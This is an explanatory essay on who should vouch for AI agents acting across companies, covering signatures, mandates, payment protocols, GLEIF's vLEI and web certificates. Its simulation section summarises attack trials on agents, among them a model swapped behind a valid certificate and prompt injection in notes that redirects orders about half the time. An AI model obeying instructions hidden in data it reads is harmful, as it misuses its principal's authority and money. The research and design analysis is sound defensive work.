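# Who should be the trust anchor for AI agents that work across organizations

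## What a trust anchor does when an agent calls another company

In computer security, a trust anchor is a party whose statements a system accepts without further confirmation. Every web browser carries a list of such parties and uses it to distinguish a bank's real site from a copy. Similarly, when an AI agent from one company requests something from another company's systems, the receiving company has to rely on someone's statement about who is asking.

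In an AI agent, a large language model plans a task, acts on it through software tools, checks the outcome and repeats until the task is done. Most companies still use their agents only internally, for work such as writing code or sorting documents, but some let them deal with outsiders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart and others that negotiate freight rates for DHL, Ryder and Flexport. These agents still deal mostly with humans, though the report treats having agents on both sides as a near-term extension of systems that already work.

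### One order, three firms

Suppose a German manufacturer needs bearings. Its purchasing agent contacts the sales agent of a supplier in Singapore, and the two agree on quantity, price and delivery date. The sales agent then calls a US carrier's booking tool, reserves air freight to Hamburg and has the carrier bill the manufacturer.

The manufacturer is the purchasing agent's operator, meaning the organization that runs it and is responsible for it. It is also the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. If an outside purchasing service ran the agent for the manufacturer, that service would be the operator and the manufacturer would be only the principal. A relying party is a firm that receives a request and must decide whether to accept it. Each of the three firms is a relying party at some point in the order.

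When the supplier receives a message in the German manufacturer's name, it cannot look inside the manufacturer's computers to see where the message came from. It needs someone to confirm that the agent that sent it belongs to the manufacturer. It also needs the manufacturer to confirm what the agent may do, for example spend up to €50,000 on bearings before Friday. A signed statement of that kind, with limits and an expiry date, is called a mandate. Before it pays, the manufacturer needs to know whether the sales agent belongs to the supplier and whether the price it quoted binds the supplier.

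The carrier is in the worst position because the request comes from Singapore, the bill goes to a German company that the carrier may never have dealt with, and the carrier needs evidence about both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this position in general terms. The service at the end of such a chain may trust the platform that called it without knowing which person is behind the request, or it may receive proof of access to a tool but no record of the delegation that led there.

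### From signatures to the anchor

The purchasing agent holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it hands out. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature over the order. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If someone changes €50,000 to €500,000, the check fails. But the check doesn't show who the holder is, so an impostor can make a pair of keys in a fraction of a second and sign orders in the manufacturer's name that pass it.

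When a manufacturer's purchasing agent calls a supplier, the supplier asks for a credential, a signed statement from someone else that the public key belongs to that agent. The supplier then needs a reason to believe the signer, whose own key needs a credential signed by somebody further up. This series of signed statements is a trust chain, and it has to end at a key that the supplier already holds and accepts without a credential. The owner of that key is the trust anchor.

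The standard definition comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. According to its *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010), a trust anchor represents "an authoritative entity via a public key and associated data". Receivers use the public key to verify signatures, and the associated data limits the kinds of information for which the anchor is trusted. The companion standard, *Trust Anchor Format* (Wallace, 2010), extends this limit to kinds of action. The US standards agency NIST lists several definitions in its *trust anchor* glossary entry. One begins "an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed". In another, the receiver trusts the key because it was built into hardware or software, or arrived through a separate secure channel, rather than because another trusted party vouches for it.

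The limits in the associated data are easy to overlook. A chamber of commerce might be a sound anchor for the statement that a manufacturer exists but know nothing about what the manufacturer's agent may spend. Reddy and Wallace describe a case where software ignores such limits. An administrator installs a key for checking timestamps in a store that several applications share, and one of them accepts the same key as authority for credentials.

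Trust anchors also have "only local significance", as Reddy and Wallace put it. Each relying party has its own store of them, which it fills itself or leaves to an administrator. A regulator can therefore name a trust anchor for agents, but the choice has no technical effect until the supplier and the carrier install the key. On the web, browser and operating system makers install the keys, and few people look at the list. Agents have no comparable list that most companies share.

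After issuing a credential, an anchor may need to revoke it, which means withdrawing it before it expires. If a thief copies the purchasing agent's private key on Tuesday, a credential that runs until Friday will pass every signature check until then. Relying parties therefore have to learn of the revocation separately, usually from a signed list of withdrawn credentials or by asking the issuer at each request. Reddy and Wallace make the anchor responsible, directly or through a delegate, for this information about the credentials it issues. If the thief has the anchor's own key, no higher party can revoke it, so every relying party must remove that key from its trust store.

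### Hierarchy, federation and web of trust

The three firms could manage without an outside anchor if each gave the other two its public key under a contract. That would take three exchanges, one for each pair. Among n firms the number is n(n−1)/2, so a hundred firms would need 4,950. A new supplier also could not take orders from a buyer until the two had exchanged keys. Three arrangements avoid these pairwise exchanges.

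In a hierarchy, one or a few roots authorize all lower issuers, much as in the existing credential system for legal entities. The root might authorize a German issuer, which signs a credential for the manufacturer, which signs one for its purchasing agent. The carrier stores only the root's key and checks each credential in the chain from the root down to the agent. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes such a design, with an Agent Root that governs the registries where agents enroll. This is simple for the carrier, but all three countries have to accept whoever runs the root.

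In a federation, separate authorities manage their own members and accept one another's under common rules. A German industry body would vouch for the manufacturer and a Singaporean one for the supplier. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated a version in which eight organizations each ran their own issuing authority with no root above them. A receiver accepted a credential only if the authority that signed it was a member and belonged to the organization named in the credential. They argue that this rule provides the main security benefit of a hierarchy, which is preventing an issuer from vouching for another organization's agents. Someone still has to decide who may join the federation. Technical standards for building federations exist, including OpenID Federation.

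A web of trust has no appointed authority. The supplier, which has traded with the manufacturer for ten years, signs a statement vouching for it, and the carrier decides how much to trust the supplier's judgment. Nobody needs permission to take part, so one party can create hundreds of false identities that vouch for each other, which is called a Sybil attack. A track record offers limited protection, because it takes many dealings to build and, as Reid and colleagues warn, a hostile counterparty can easily manipulate it.

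### Why agents are harder than websites or employees

Websites raised the same problem in the 1990s, and an industry of credential issuers developed in response. Websites are a fairly easy case because they keep one name for years and a person usually decides what to buy. Employees are also an easier case than agents, since they have a contract and a job to lose.

An agent may exist for a few minutes, and the manufacturer could start a new one for every order and run hundreds at once. Reid and colleagues point out that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient, so any deterrent has to act on the operator. Agents started from one specification also share its flaws, and revoking one misbehaving agent's credential leaves the others running.

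Companies have so many agents to manage that they are tempted to take shortcuts. In the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, automatic registration let any program obtain credentials with no link to an accountable person or firm, according to South (2025) in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. Other companies give agents a long-lived access key or an employee's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns against both, because anyone who obtains the key can use it and a shared password makes it hard to tell whether the employee or the agent acted. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, tied to the user or system that operates them, and credentials as short-lived as the agents.

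Agents also create other agents. The purchasing agent might start one sub-agent to compare prices and another to prepare customs papers. The customs agent does not need to place orders, so its permissions should be narrower. South describes two ways to narrow them. A central server can issue each sub-agent a more limited token, a small digital pass. This keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler, but it delays every handover. Alternatively, the agent that holds a token can add tighter limits to it and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This suits agents with no prior relationship that need to work quickly, but if the manufacturer withdraws the original authority, there is no clear way to cancel the tokens already in circulation.

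Delegation becomes more difficult when it leaves the firm. The carrier ought to verify the whole chain back to the manufacturer, but the credential of the last agent to call covers only one step. Surapani and colleagues list questions that firms in this position have not settled: who may assert an agent's role, how fast partners learn that an earlier statement no longer holds, how one firm's task limits translate into another's permissions, and whose evidence is used to assign responsibility when the chain causes harm. Better signatures would not answer these questions, which are about which institutions have authority and what their obligations are.

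Finally, an agent can change while its credential stays the same. Its behavior depends on the model, tools and instructions it runs with, and the operator can replace any of them at any time without changing the key. Nguyen and Husain therefore have the receiver check an attestation, which is signed evidence of what the agent is running.

### Why company logins do not settle the question

Companies already use an identity provider, the service that manages their accounts, to control who may do what. When an employee signs in, the provider issues a signed token that internal tools accept because the IT department configured them to. The identity provider is therefore the trust anchor inside the company, and nobody has to negotiate over it. South finds that this works well for an agent that stays inside, such as an assistant that queries the company's customer records.

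The carrier's booking tool will reject a token from the manufacturer's identity provider because the carrier never configured it to accept one. Systems that identify a program by the infrastructure it runs on have the same limit, since the carrier cannot inspect a server in Germany. South describes a financial adviser's agent that collects data from a user's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider has authority across all three. One remedy in development lets the agent exchange a token from the first organization for one at the next, with the user's identity carried over. But the next organization will do this only if it already accepts the first one's signature, so the technique does not settle whose signatures to trust.

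The protocols and toolkits for agents don't settle it either. Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for agents that work across companies, has each agent publish a signed card listing the login methods it supports. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that the protocol has no identity and access management of its own and leaves federation and authorization to whoever implements it. Nguyen and Husain examined seven common agent frameworks and found none that gives an agent an identity another organization can verify.

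Official guidance is not close either. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines NIST's first project on agent identity, which concentrates on agents inside an enterprise. Outside agents from untrusted sources "will not be addressed under this initial effort". The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

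### Two tests

Any of the three arrangements can look adequate while orders go through. Two tests reveal the differences that appear when something goes wrong.

The tracing test is whether an investigator can trace a disputed action to someone who answers for it. Suppose the bearings arrive and the manufacturer denies having ordered them. Each of the three firms has its own log. Attribution, which means establishing which agent, operator and principal stand behind an action, fails if nothing links those logs. Reid and colleagues call this failure a broken attribution chain. They propose that each firm sign its own records, but concede that a signature commits the firm to its account without proving the account true. Identifying the agent is not enough, because it may have stopped running, so the trail must end at a person or company that the injured party can pursue.

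The stopping test measures how fast someone who discovers harm can get every relying party to refuse the agent, and how soon the people affected hear about it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorizes its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realizes partway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer cannot undo the purchase alone and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. In the bearings order, a similar correction would have to reach the supplier in Singapore and then the carrier's booking tool in the United States before the plane took off.

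## Deciding what the anchor must vouch for

No single party can vouch for everything the US carrier wants to know before it books freight for the bearings. A German company registrar can confirm that the manufacturer exists but doesn't know which of the manufacturer's programs is placing orders. The manufacturer does know, but it isn't a reliable source on its own conduct. The carrier therefore has to break "can we trust this agent?" into five separate claims and ask who can know each one. The claims are which legal entity is behind the agent, which key belongs to the agent, what the agent may do, what it is running and how it has behaved.

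### Who is in a position to know

Registrars know which legal entities exist, and banks know this about customers whose papers they have examined. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) is another candidate for the anchor. It oversees an international system of identity codes for companies and a chain of digital credentials built on that system. Legal identity changes slowly, so an outside anchor can check it once and the result stays useful for months.

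Only the operator knows at first hand which key belongs to which agent, because the operator starts the agent and gives it the key. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper by GLEIF staff and outside contributors, compares three possible issuers for the credentials that describe an agent: the cloud provider that hosts it, the organization that uses it, or a specialist attestation service. The paper favors the organization that uses the agent, because the agent's authority already comes from it. Either of the others would add a party whose own identity and authority the receiver must check. The paper concedes that outside issuers would fit the existing digital certificate market more closely. But companies will start, change and retire agents constantly, and the paper warns that credential systems may struggle if each step needs a third party to sign.

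An agent's principal decides what the agent may do. When an agent buys bearings for a manufacturer, only the manufacturer knows that it wants to spend up to €50,000 before Friday. If an outside purchasing service operates the agent, the service can pass along the manufacturer's mandate, but a mandate the service wrote itself would not prove what the manufacturer wants.

Whoever controls the machine, usually the operator or its cloud provider, can see what the agent is running. A company that hosts the model also knows which model answered. Some processors can measure the software they run and sign the result with a key the operator cannot extract. The receiver then relies on the chip's maker.

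Conduct is the hardest of the five to anchor because the records are scattered. The supplier has records of ten years of orders and the carrier has records of its own bookings, while the operator's logs cover everything but come from an interested party. A web of trust relies on reputation scores, which are meant to pool these records. Using them also assumes that an agent with a good record is still the same agent after its operator replaces the model.

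An outside anchor can therefore vouch for less than it first appears, but it may only need to vouch for the manufacturer's legal identity. Once the supplier accepts that identity, the manufacturer can sign for its own agents' keys and mandates. It would gain little by lying about these, because its signature would bind it. It has much less reason to be honest about switching to a cheaper model last week or botching an order in March. For those claims, the supplier needs a witness other than the manufacturer, or limits that hold whether or not the claims are true.

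### How a mandate is built and checked

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares knowing an agent's identity to knowing who is knocking, which doesn't settle whether to open the door. Payments companies have gone furthest in working out what else the anchor must vouch for. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

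AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for a purchase. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The credential provider (the company that supplies the card or account details) and the payment processor both check the payment mandate. Each mandate can start in an open form that contains the customer's limits, and it ends in a closed form that covers one specific cart.

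AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for buying a pair of limited-edition sneakers. The agent first drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate specifies the exact shoe, a quantity of one and a single permitted shop. The payment mandate specifies the same shop and a maximum of $200. Both include the agent's public key and expire after an hour. A program called the trusted surface then shows the terms to the customer, confirms the customer's identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs. AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code for this step and bars language models from it, because it treats any agent as a potential attacker.

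The customer can now leave. Once the agent fills a cart, the shop signs a record of the item and its price, $199. The agent then creates the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. They include a hash of the shop's record, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the record. The credential provider checks the signature on the open payment mandate and confirms that the mandate contains the agent's key, that $199 is within the $200 limit, and that the shop is the permitted payee. If these checks pass, it releases a payment token. The shop runs equivalent checks on the goods. The shop and the payment processor each return a signed receipt, so that in a dispute the parties can compare what the customer allowed, what the agent agreed to and what the shop offered.

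The agent reveals only the limits that are relevant to the purchase. If a customer permits ten shops, the shop making the sale does not need to know about the other nine.

A ceiling on one purchase is easy to enforce because the checker needs only the mandate and the price. A total budget is harder because someone has to add up what the agent has already spent. GLEIF's contributors distinguish a mandate's document, which stays fixed and which a receiver can store, from its state, which is how much of the limit is left and whether the principal has revoked it. In the bearings order, an agent that showed the same €50,000 mandate to two suppliers could place two valid orders for €50,000 each. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so enforcing the rule depends on a credential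 provider or card network that sees both payments. If the two suppliers invoice the manufacturer directly, no such provider or network is involved.

The customer's signature needs an anchor too. AP2 lets the verifier rely on either the customer's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers. With a list, the company that supplies the shopping agent signs with its own key, as in the sneaker sample, and the shop trusts that company's claim that the customer approved. Customers then don't need to obtain credentials, but the agent's supplier becomes the anchor for a fact that only the customer knows firsthand, and the shop cannot tell an honest record of consent from an invented one. Contracts and law determine who pays when the record is wrong.

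AP2 v0.2 does not cover one agent handing a mandate to another, so it would not apply to the Singapore sales agent that books a US carrier at the German manufacturer's expense.

GLEIF's contributors propose an Agent Mandate Credential for use between companies. In their example, a chief financial officer authorizes a treasury agent to exchange currencies. The officer already holds a credential, signed on the company's behalf, that proves their role. They use it to sign a mandate that lists the permitted actions, the transaction limit, the permitted counterparties and the expiry date. The agent's identifier is created as a delegate of the officer's identifier, which links the agent to a named person from the start.

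The agent sends the payment instruction with the whole chain: the company's identity, the officer's role and the mandate. The payment provider verifies each signature, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, checks the transaction against the limits and then executes it. Only the provider holds the account passwords, so a hijacked agent cannot leak them. The agent's authority rests on the principal's own signature rather than on a list of providers, as in AP2, but every company must first obtain an identity credential that all the receivers accept.

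The credential is still a design, and GLEIF's contributors have not yet decided its exact fields. They call a standard interface at payment providers the critical condition for adoption. They also leave open whether an agent may pass its mandate to a sub-agent or whether each sub-agent needs its own. GLEIF has a stake in the outcome because the mandate would extend the identifier system it oversees.

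Some facts change after the officer signs. A government might add the supplier to a sanctions list on Wednesday, and a mandate signed on Tuesday would not reflect it. GLEIF's contributors therefore want a second check at the moment of payment, separate from the credential. They say the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity network, a specialist startup or the buyer itself could run it, but decline to choose because each has commercial reasons to want the job.

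### What each check stopped in a simulation

Nguyen and Husain used their simulated federation to measure how much each kind of evidence is worth. Each of the eight organizations ran the same five agents. Four resembled university offices, such as admissions and financial aid, and the fifth handled contact with other organizations. The researchers wrote 14 attacks and ran 75 trials of each, testing five wordings on five models three times. A panel of five models read the transcripts and voted on whether the attack had failed. The researchers then reran the trials, switching on one set of checks after another.

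The first check was a signature on every request, and the second was a certificate from a member organization's issuing authority. The third was attestation, which compared the agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved version. The last was a set of rules in the receiver's own code, which let another organization read records but not change them, prevented transactions from being processed twice and blocked bulk reads of financial aid records. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the attack failed.

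| Attack | No checks | Signatures | + Certificates | + Attestation | + Receiver's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent's model secretly swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One organization orders a change to another's records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Hidden instructions in data (prompt injection) | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| All 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

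The initial 43% came from the models themselves, which sometimes refused harmful requests without any outside check. Signatures and certificates, the evidence most agent identity proposals focus on, raised the figure to 61%. The remaining gains came from attestation and from rules the receiver applied without relying on anyone's claims. The checks barely affected ordinary tasks, which succeeded 92% of the time with all of them on and 91% with none. They added about 174 microseconds to each request.

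In the swapped-model attack, the researchers replaced the model behind one agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo and left the agent's key and certificate unchanged. The substitute did its job normally, so there was no suspicious behavior to notice. Adding a check on the model raised detection from 0% to 100%. The improvement is real but follows somewhat automatically from the setup, since nothing else in the system could have caught the swap and the check was a simple comparison.

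A receiver also learns less from that comparison than the word "attestation" suggests. The simulation checked the build of the agent that answered the request, and the check ran inside the same program as the agent. The carrier in the bearings order would care more about the agent that made the request. Nguyen and Husain's released software does cover that agent, by requiring a signed report of what it is running, but the experiment did not measure that part. The caller's own host writes the report, so an intruder who controls the host can falsify it. The operator's own authority also signs the list of approved models and instructions, so a match shows that the agent is what its operator intended, but not whether the operator chose well.

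Hardware-backed measurement would solve the problem of false reports, but Nguyen and Husain have not built it. GLEIF's contributors likewise list proof of an agent's running state as unsolved. One design they describe, from the security firm Terminal 3, reduces how much needs proving. It lets any model do the planning but treats that model as untrusted. Separate software on protected hardware holds the keys, applies the limits and signs the transactions. A receiver would then need evidence about a small piece of conventional code, which is much easier to inspect than a language model.

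Other limits affect the numbers. All eight organizations ran in one process on one machine, with no network between them, and the attack trials used only two of them. Three of the 14 attacks ran only with no checks and with the check designed to stop them, and the researchers inferred the results in the other columns. For the 11 attacks that ran at every stage, the rise was from 40% to 80%. The five models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were small or old, and four of them were also on the judging panel. Results for attacks that no check targeted drifted by 10 to 25 points between stages, so small differences in a row mean little. The large jumps are more reliable because they come from code that gives the same answer whichever model is running. The simulation did not test signed mandates. A single monitor could see where every request began, so the researchers left out the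 delegation tokens that separate companies would need.

The average success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hid an instruction in notes the agent read while working, stayed near 52% throughout. Rates ranged from 0% on two models to 93% on another, so a newer model might do far better or no better. Credentials make no difference in either case because, as Surapani and colleagues explain, untrusted text takes on the authority of the person who gave the agent its task. If a purchasing agent follows an instruction in a parts catalog to order from a different firm, the resulting order still has a genuine key, certificate and mandate.

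The mandate at least caps any single order of this kind at €50,000, which is a good reason for the manufacturer to write narrow mandates. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends that the receiver add its own limits, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything irreversible, a receipt and a way to undo. He points out that some agents will work through the customer's ordinary browser session and present no credentials. Limits on the action still apply in that case.

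### Whether to identify the agent or the party behind it

Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every agent needs a durable cryptographic proof of what it is and who deployed it. He also wants a human to set the agent's limits and a real person to be able to withdraw its authority at any time.

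GLEIF's contributors agree about the limits and the accountable person, but they doubt that a durable identity for the agent itself is coming soon, because an agent's parts keep changing. They would have receivers establish who controls the agent, what it may do and for how long, and postpone the question of what the agent is. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, supports this doubt, since AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often several instances on several models. It also explains that the problem won't go away, because somebody has to work out which AI acted before a court can hold anyone accountable.

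In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after debates at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force in San Francisco, Flanagan (2026) asks why a service would want to identify an agent. It might want to settle liability, serve agents more efficiently, keep attackers out, or protect a business that depends on people seeing advertisements. Each purpose requires different information, and some may not require identifying the agent at all.

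Participants at the meeting also discussed the difference between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running copy, which matters in the bearings order. To stop a purchasing agent that keeps ordering twice, the carrier needs the key of that one copy. If a fault affects every agent that the manufacturer runs on one version, the carrier needs to know the version. For an unpaid freight bill, it needs only the manufacturer's legal name. So a short-lived key that can be traced to a legal entity would serve the carrier for most purposes. Shikiar's durable identity is useful mainly where receivers want to build up a record of conduct.

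Flanagan's main worry is privacy. Suppose someone tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Their browsing history would show visits to some airline sites, but the agent's instructions would include the condition, the budget and the secret interview. No airline needs all of that, but if services exchange stable identifiers to trust the agent, somebody may be able to combine these details across many services.

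The reply to Flanagan, part of which she makes herself, is that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. GLEIF's contributors distinguish a transaction that others can verify from one that others can see. An agent could prove that its spending limit covers a price without revealing the limit, and only an auditor or court entitled to the full details could see them. AP2 already implements a modest version of this through partial disclosure. Flanagan's objection still matters for implementation, because reusing one identifier everywhere would undo the protection. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a middle course that needs the same caution. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, offers a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without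 naming the person. If the code were the same on every site, it could be used to track that person across them.

The objection is weaker between companies, since the manufacturer's name will be on the freight bill anyway, but it still applies. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that certificates and logs can expose which organizations deal with each other, and GLEIF's contributors worry that payment records reveal suppliers and prices. Their own mandate also identifies a person, because the chain the agent presents includes the credential of the officer who signed. A chief financial officer's name is usually public, but a purchasing clerk might object to having theirs sent to every supplier and carrier the agent contacts.

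## How a single hierarchy works and how it is policed

If the manufacturer can sign for its own agents, the outside anchor only has to certify the manufacturer. Two working hierarchies nearly do this. The web's certificate system certifies whoever controls a domain name, and GLEIF's system certifies registered legal entities.

### How the web vouches for a domain

Websites get their credentials, called certificates, from certificate authorities, which are companies or nonprofits that issue them. Suppose the manufacturer wants a certificate for agents.manufacturer.example. Its server creates a key pair and sends the public key to an authority. The authority replies with a random value and asks the manufacturer to publish it at a particular address on the site or in the domain's public records. If the value appears there, the authority concludes that the applicant controls the domain, and it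 doesn't need to know what the applicant makes or whether it is a company.

Before it issues the certificate, the authority submits a draft to several public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. Anyone can read a log. Its operator can add entries but cannot change old ones without leaving mathematical evidence. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the entry, normally within a day. The authority adds the timestamps to the certificate and signs it with a key that leads up to one of its roots.

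A browser that connects to the site checks that the signatures lead to a root on its own list, that the certificate covers the address and has not expired, and that it contains enough timestamps. The manufacturer can watch the logs for its own name and notice any certificate it did not request.

There were 411.6 million registered domain names at the end of September 2026, 33 million more than a year earlier, according to CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026*. Some names have no certificate and others have dozens, but hundreds of millions of certificates are in use. All of them lead back to the roots on the browsers' lists, which number on the order of a hundred.

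Browsers use this arrangement to check the party that answers a call, so a purchasing agent, which makes the call, can't simply reuse it. Public certificates used to work for both parties, but Google is ending their use for callers, as Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome’s Root Program Policy v1.8* explains. Intermediate authorities created since June 15, 2026 may certify only servers, and from March 15, 2027 the same limit applies to every new website certificate. A company that wants certificates for its callers will have to use a private authority, and the supplier would have to install that authority's root itself.

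The manufacturer can get around this by publishing its agents' public keys at a fixed address on its own website. The agent signs each request and includes the address. The supplier's system fetches the key over an ordinary secure connection, and the web certificate shows that the key came from the manufacturer's domain. The manufacturer can add a key when it starts an agent and delete it when the agent stops, without asking anyone.

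The supplier learns that the order came from an agent approved by whoever controls the domain. That is enough for a supplier that has traded with the manufacturer for ten years and knows its domain, but the US carrier doesn't know it. A fraudster can register manufacturer-orders.example, get a valid certificate within minutes and publish keys there. Certificate authorities also sell certificates that include a company's legal name, after checking its registration, but most certificates leave the name out.

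### Names for agents

The Agent Name Service (ANS), an open specification, extends domain names to agents. The project's overview, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, uses the example ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, which combines a version number, an agent's name and a domain. A registration authority records the agent, a transparency log keeps a public history, and another agent can check the resulting receipt offline. The checking agent verifies that the name belongs to the domain, the registration is current and the caller holds the right key.

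The version number would let the carrier refuse a faulty version by name. But the operator writes the number, so it can replace the model without changing the name. The project leaves permissions to the application that receives the call, which still needs a mandate. The project's published specifications are drafts.

ANS requires the supplier to trust two more parties, the registration authority and the log operator. On the web, browser makers decide which logs to accept, but with ANS the supplier has to decide whose registry to accept, and anyone can run the reference software. Competitors could also read the public log, and if the manufacturer registered a new agent for each order, they could count its orders. Registering one name per version and keeping the short-lived keys private would avoid this.

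### How GLEIF vouches for a company

GLEIF's hierarchy starts from the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company or other organization. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, founded GLEIF in 2014 after the G20 called for a single system to identify the parties to financial transactions. To get an LEI, the manufacturer applies to an accredited issuer, which checks its name, address and legal form against a public source such as the commercial register. The manufacturer must renew the LEI every year.

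A company's Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is public, so anyone can copy it. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) proposes a way for agents to use GLEIF's system and separates three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, the receiver relies on its own earlier checks of the customer. At the second, the agent's identity document contains an LEI, which shows that the issuer recorded that company as the owner and that the company exists, but not that the company agreed. Only the highest level shows the company's agreement, because the company holds a credential bound to that particular agent. Hood's proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, but the distinction holds for any protocol that puts a company code in a message.

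The credential at the highest level is the verifiable LEI (vLEI). Its chain starts with GLEIF, which holds the root identifier. GLEIF's *Introducing the verifiable LEI (vLEI)* describes how the foundation delegates identifiers to Qualified vLEI Issuers, organizations that have passed its qualification program. The manufacturer chooses one of these issuers, which checks the company and its representatives, then signs a credential that ties the company's key to its LEI.

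Role credentials are the next level of the hierarchy. GLEIF's *Expanding the verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem* (2025) distinguishes official roles, such as chief financial officer, from functional ones, which a company can define under a scheme agreed with other parties. A head of purchasing might hold a functional role credential. The agent would sit below this role, and its mandate would be the credential that GLEIF's contributors have proposed, signed by the head of purchasing.

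The supplier would check this chain from the agent's signature up to GLEIF's key, the only key it has to install. Each link adds work to the check, as GLEIF's contributors point out, and a receiver that stores earlier results to save work is relying on older information. The check gives the supplier the name of a company it can invoice and sue, but doesn't show whether that company pays its bills.

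The vLEI system gives each identifier its own signed history of key changes instead of keeping a public log of every certificate. Servers called witnesses keep copies of this history, so the holder cannot easily show one version to the supplier and another to the carrier. GLEIF's *Trust Assurance Framework* (2026) requires the foundation to run its own pool of witnesses. The supplier reads the history to check whether a key or credential is still valid.

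Far more companies hold LEIs than use vLEIs. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* lists nearly 3 million active LEIs, a record. According to Kech's *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (2026), the code already appears in regulatory reporting in more than 100 jurisdictions. But many holders let their codes lapse. GLEIF reports that the renewal rate in the second quarter of 2026 was 57.1% worldwide and 74.4% in Germany. Hood proposes that receivers reject lapsed codes, so some real companies would fail the check because they had not renewed.

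In the same annual report, the chair and chief executive give figures for active LEIs and new vLEI issuers but not for vLEIs. In November 2025 GLEIF had eight qualified issuers, six in Asia, one in the EU and one in the United States, with another 17 organizations in its pipeline. A year later GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* lists a ninth, TrustAsia, which qualified on October 12, 2026. If the German manufacturer wanted an issuer in the EU, it would probably have only one choice.

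Much of the use is still experimental. *JV including Toppan wins subsidy for PoC to use vLEIs* (Burt, 2026) reports a subsidized trial in Osaka Prefecture, where a joint venture will use vLEIs to simplify checks on exporters that want to sell their unpaid invoices for cash. Kech, GLEIF's chief executive, describes a hackathon prototype that lets a customer verify during a call which company is behind a voice or chat agent. A supplier that required vLEIs today would turn away nearly every buyer.

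The two hierarchies can work together. Hood allows the document that describes an agent's owner to record both an LEI and a domain. The supplier could then check the domain in a fraction of a second and use the LEI to identify a company it can sue. Someone has to vouch for the link between the two, because a web certificate does not normally show the LEI and a fraudster could list the manufacturer's LEI next to his own domain. The manufacturer could do this by signing with its vLEI key or by listing the domain in a register it controls.

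### Who disciplines a root

In both systems the root has authority over the issuers, but on the web other organizations also have authority over the root. According to Google, its root program decides which website certificates Chrome accepts by default. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, keep their own lists of trusted roots. An authority that wants its root on a list has to accept the rules of the organization that keeps it.

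In 2024, Google used this power against Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traced persistent problems at the company back to 2020 and described its difficulties with Mozilla and other list keepers. A few hours after that newsletter came out, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and it later set the start date at November 12, 2024. Entrust had promised improvements, but Google's notice to the industry described the latest commitments as little different from earlier ones that the company had failed to keep.

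Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes a statement in which Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that there were "no security implications to the events that led to this distrust event". This only partly addressed Google's reasoning. Google had decided that an authority that kept making mistakes and missing its own deadlines was too risky to keep, whether or not anyone had been harmed yet. It did not say that Entrust's keys had been stolen.

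Google used the public logs to enforce the decision. Chrome kept accepting certificates with log timestamps from before the cutoff and refused newer ones, so existing customers had time to move. Entrust could not evade the rule by backdating new certificates, because the timestamps came from the logs.

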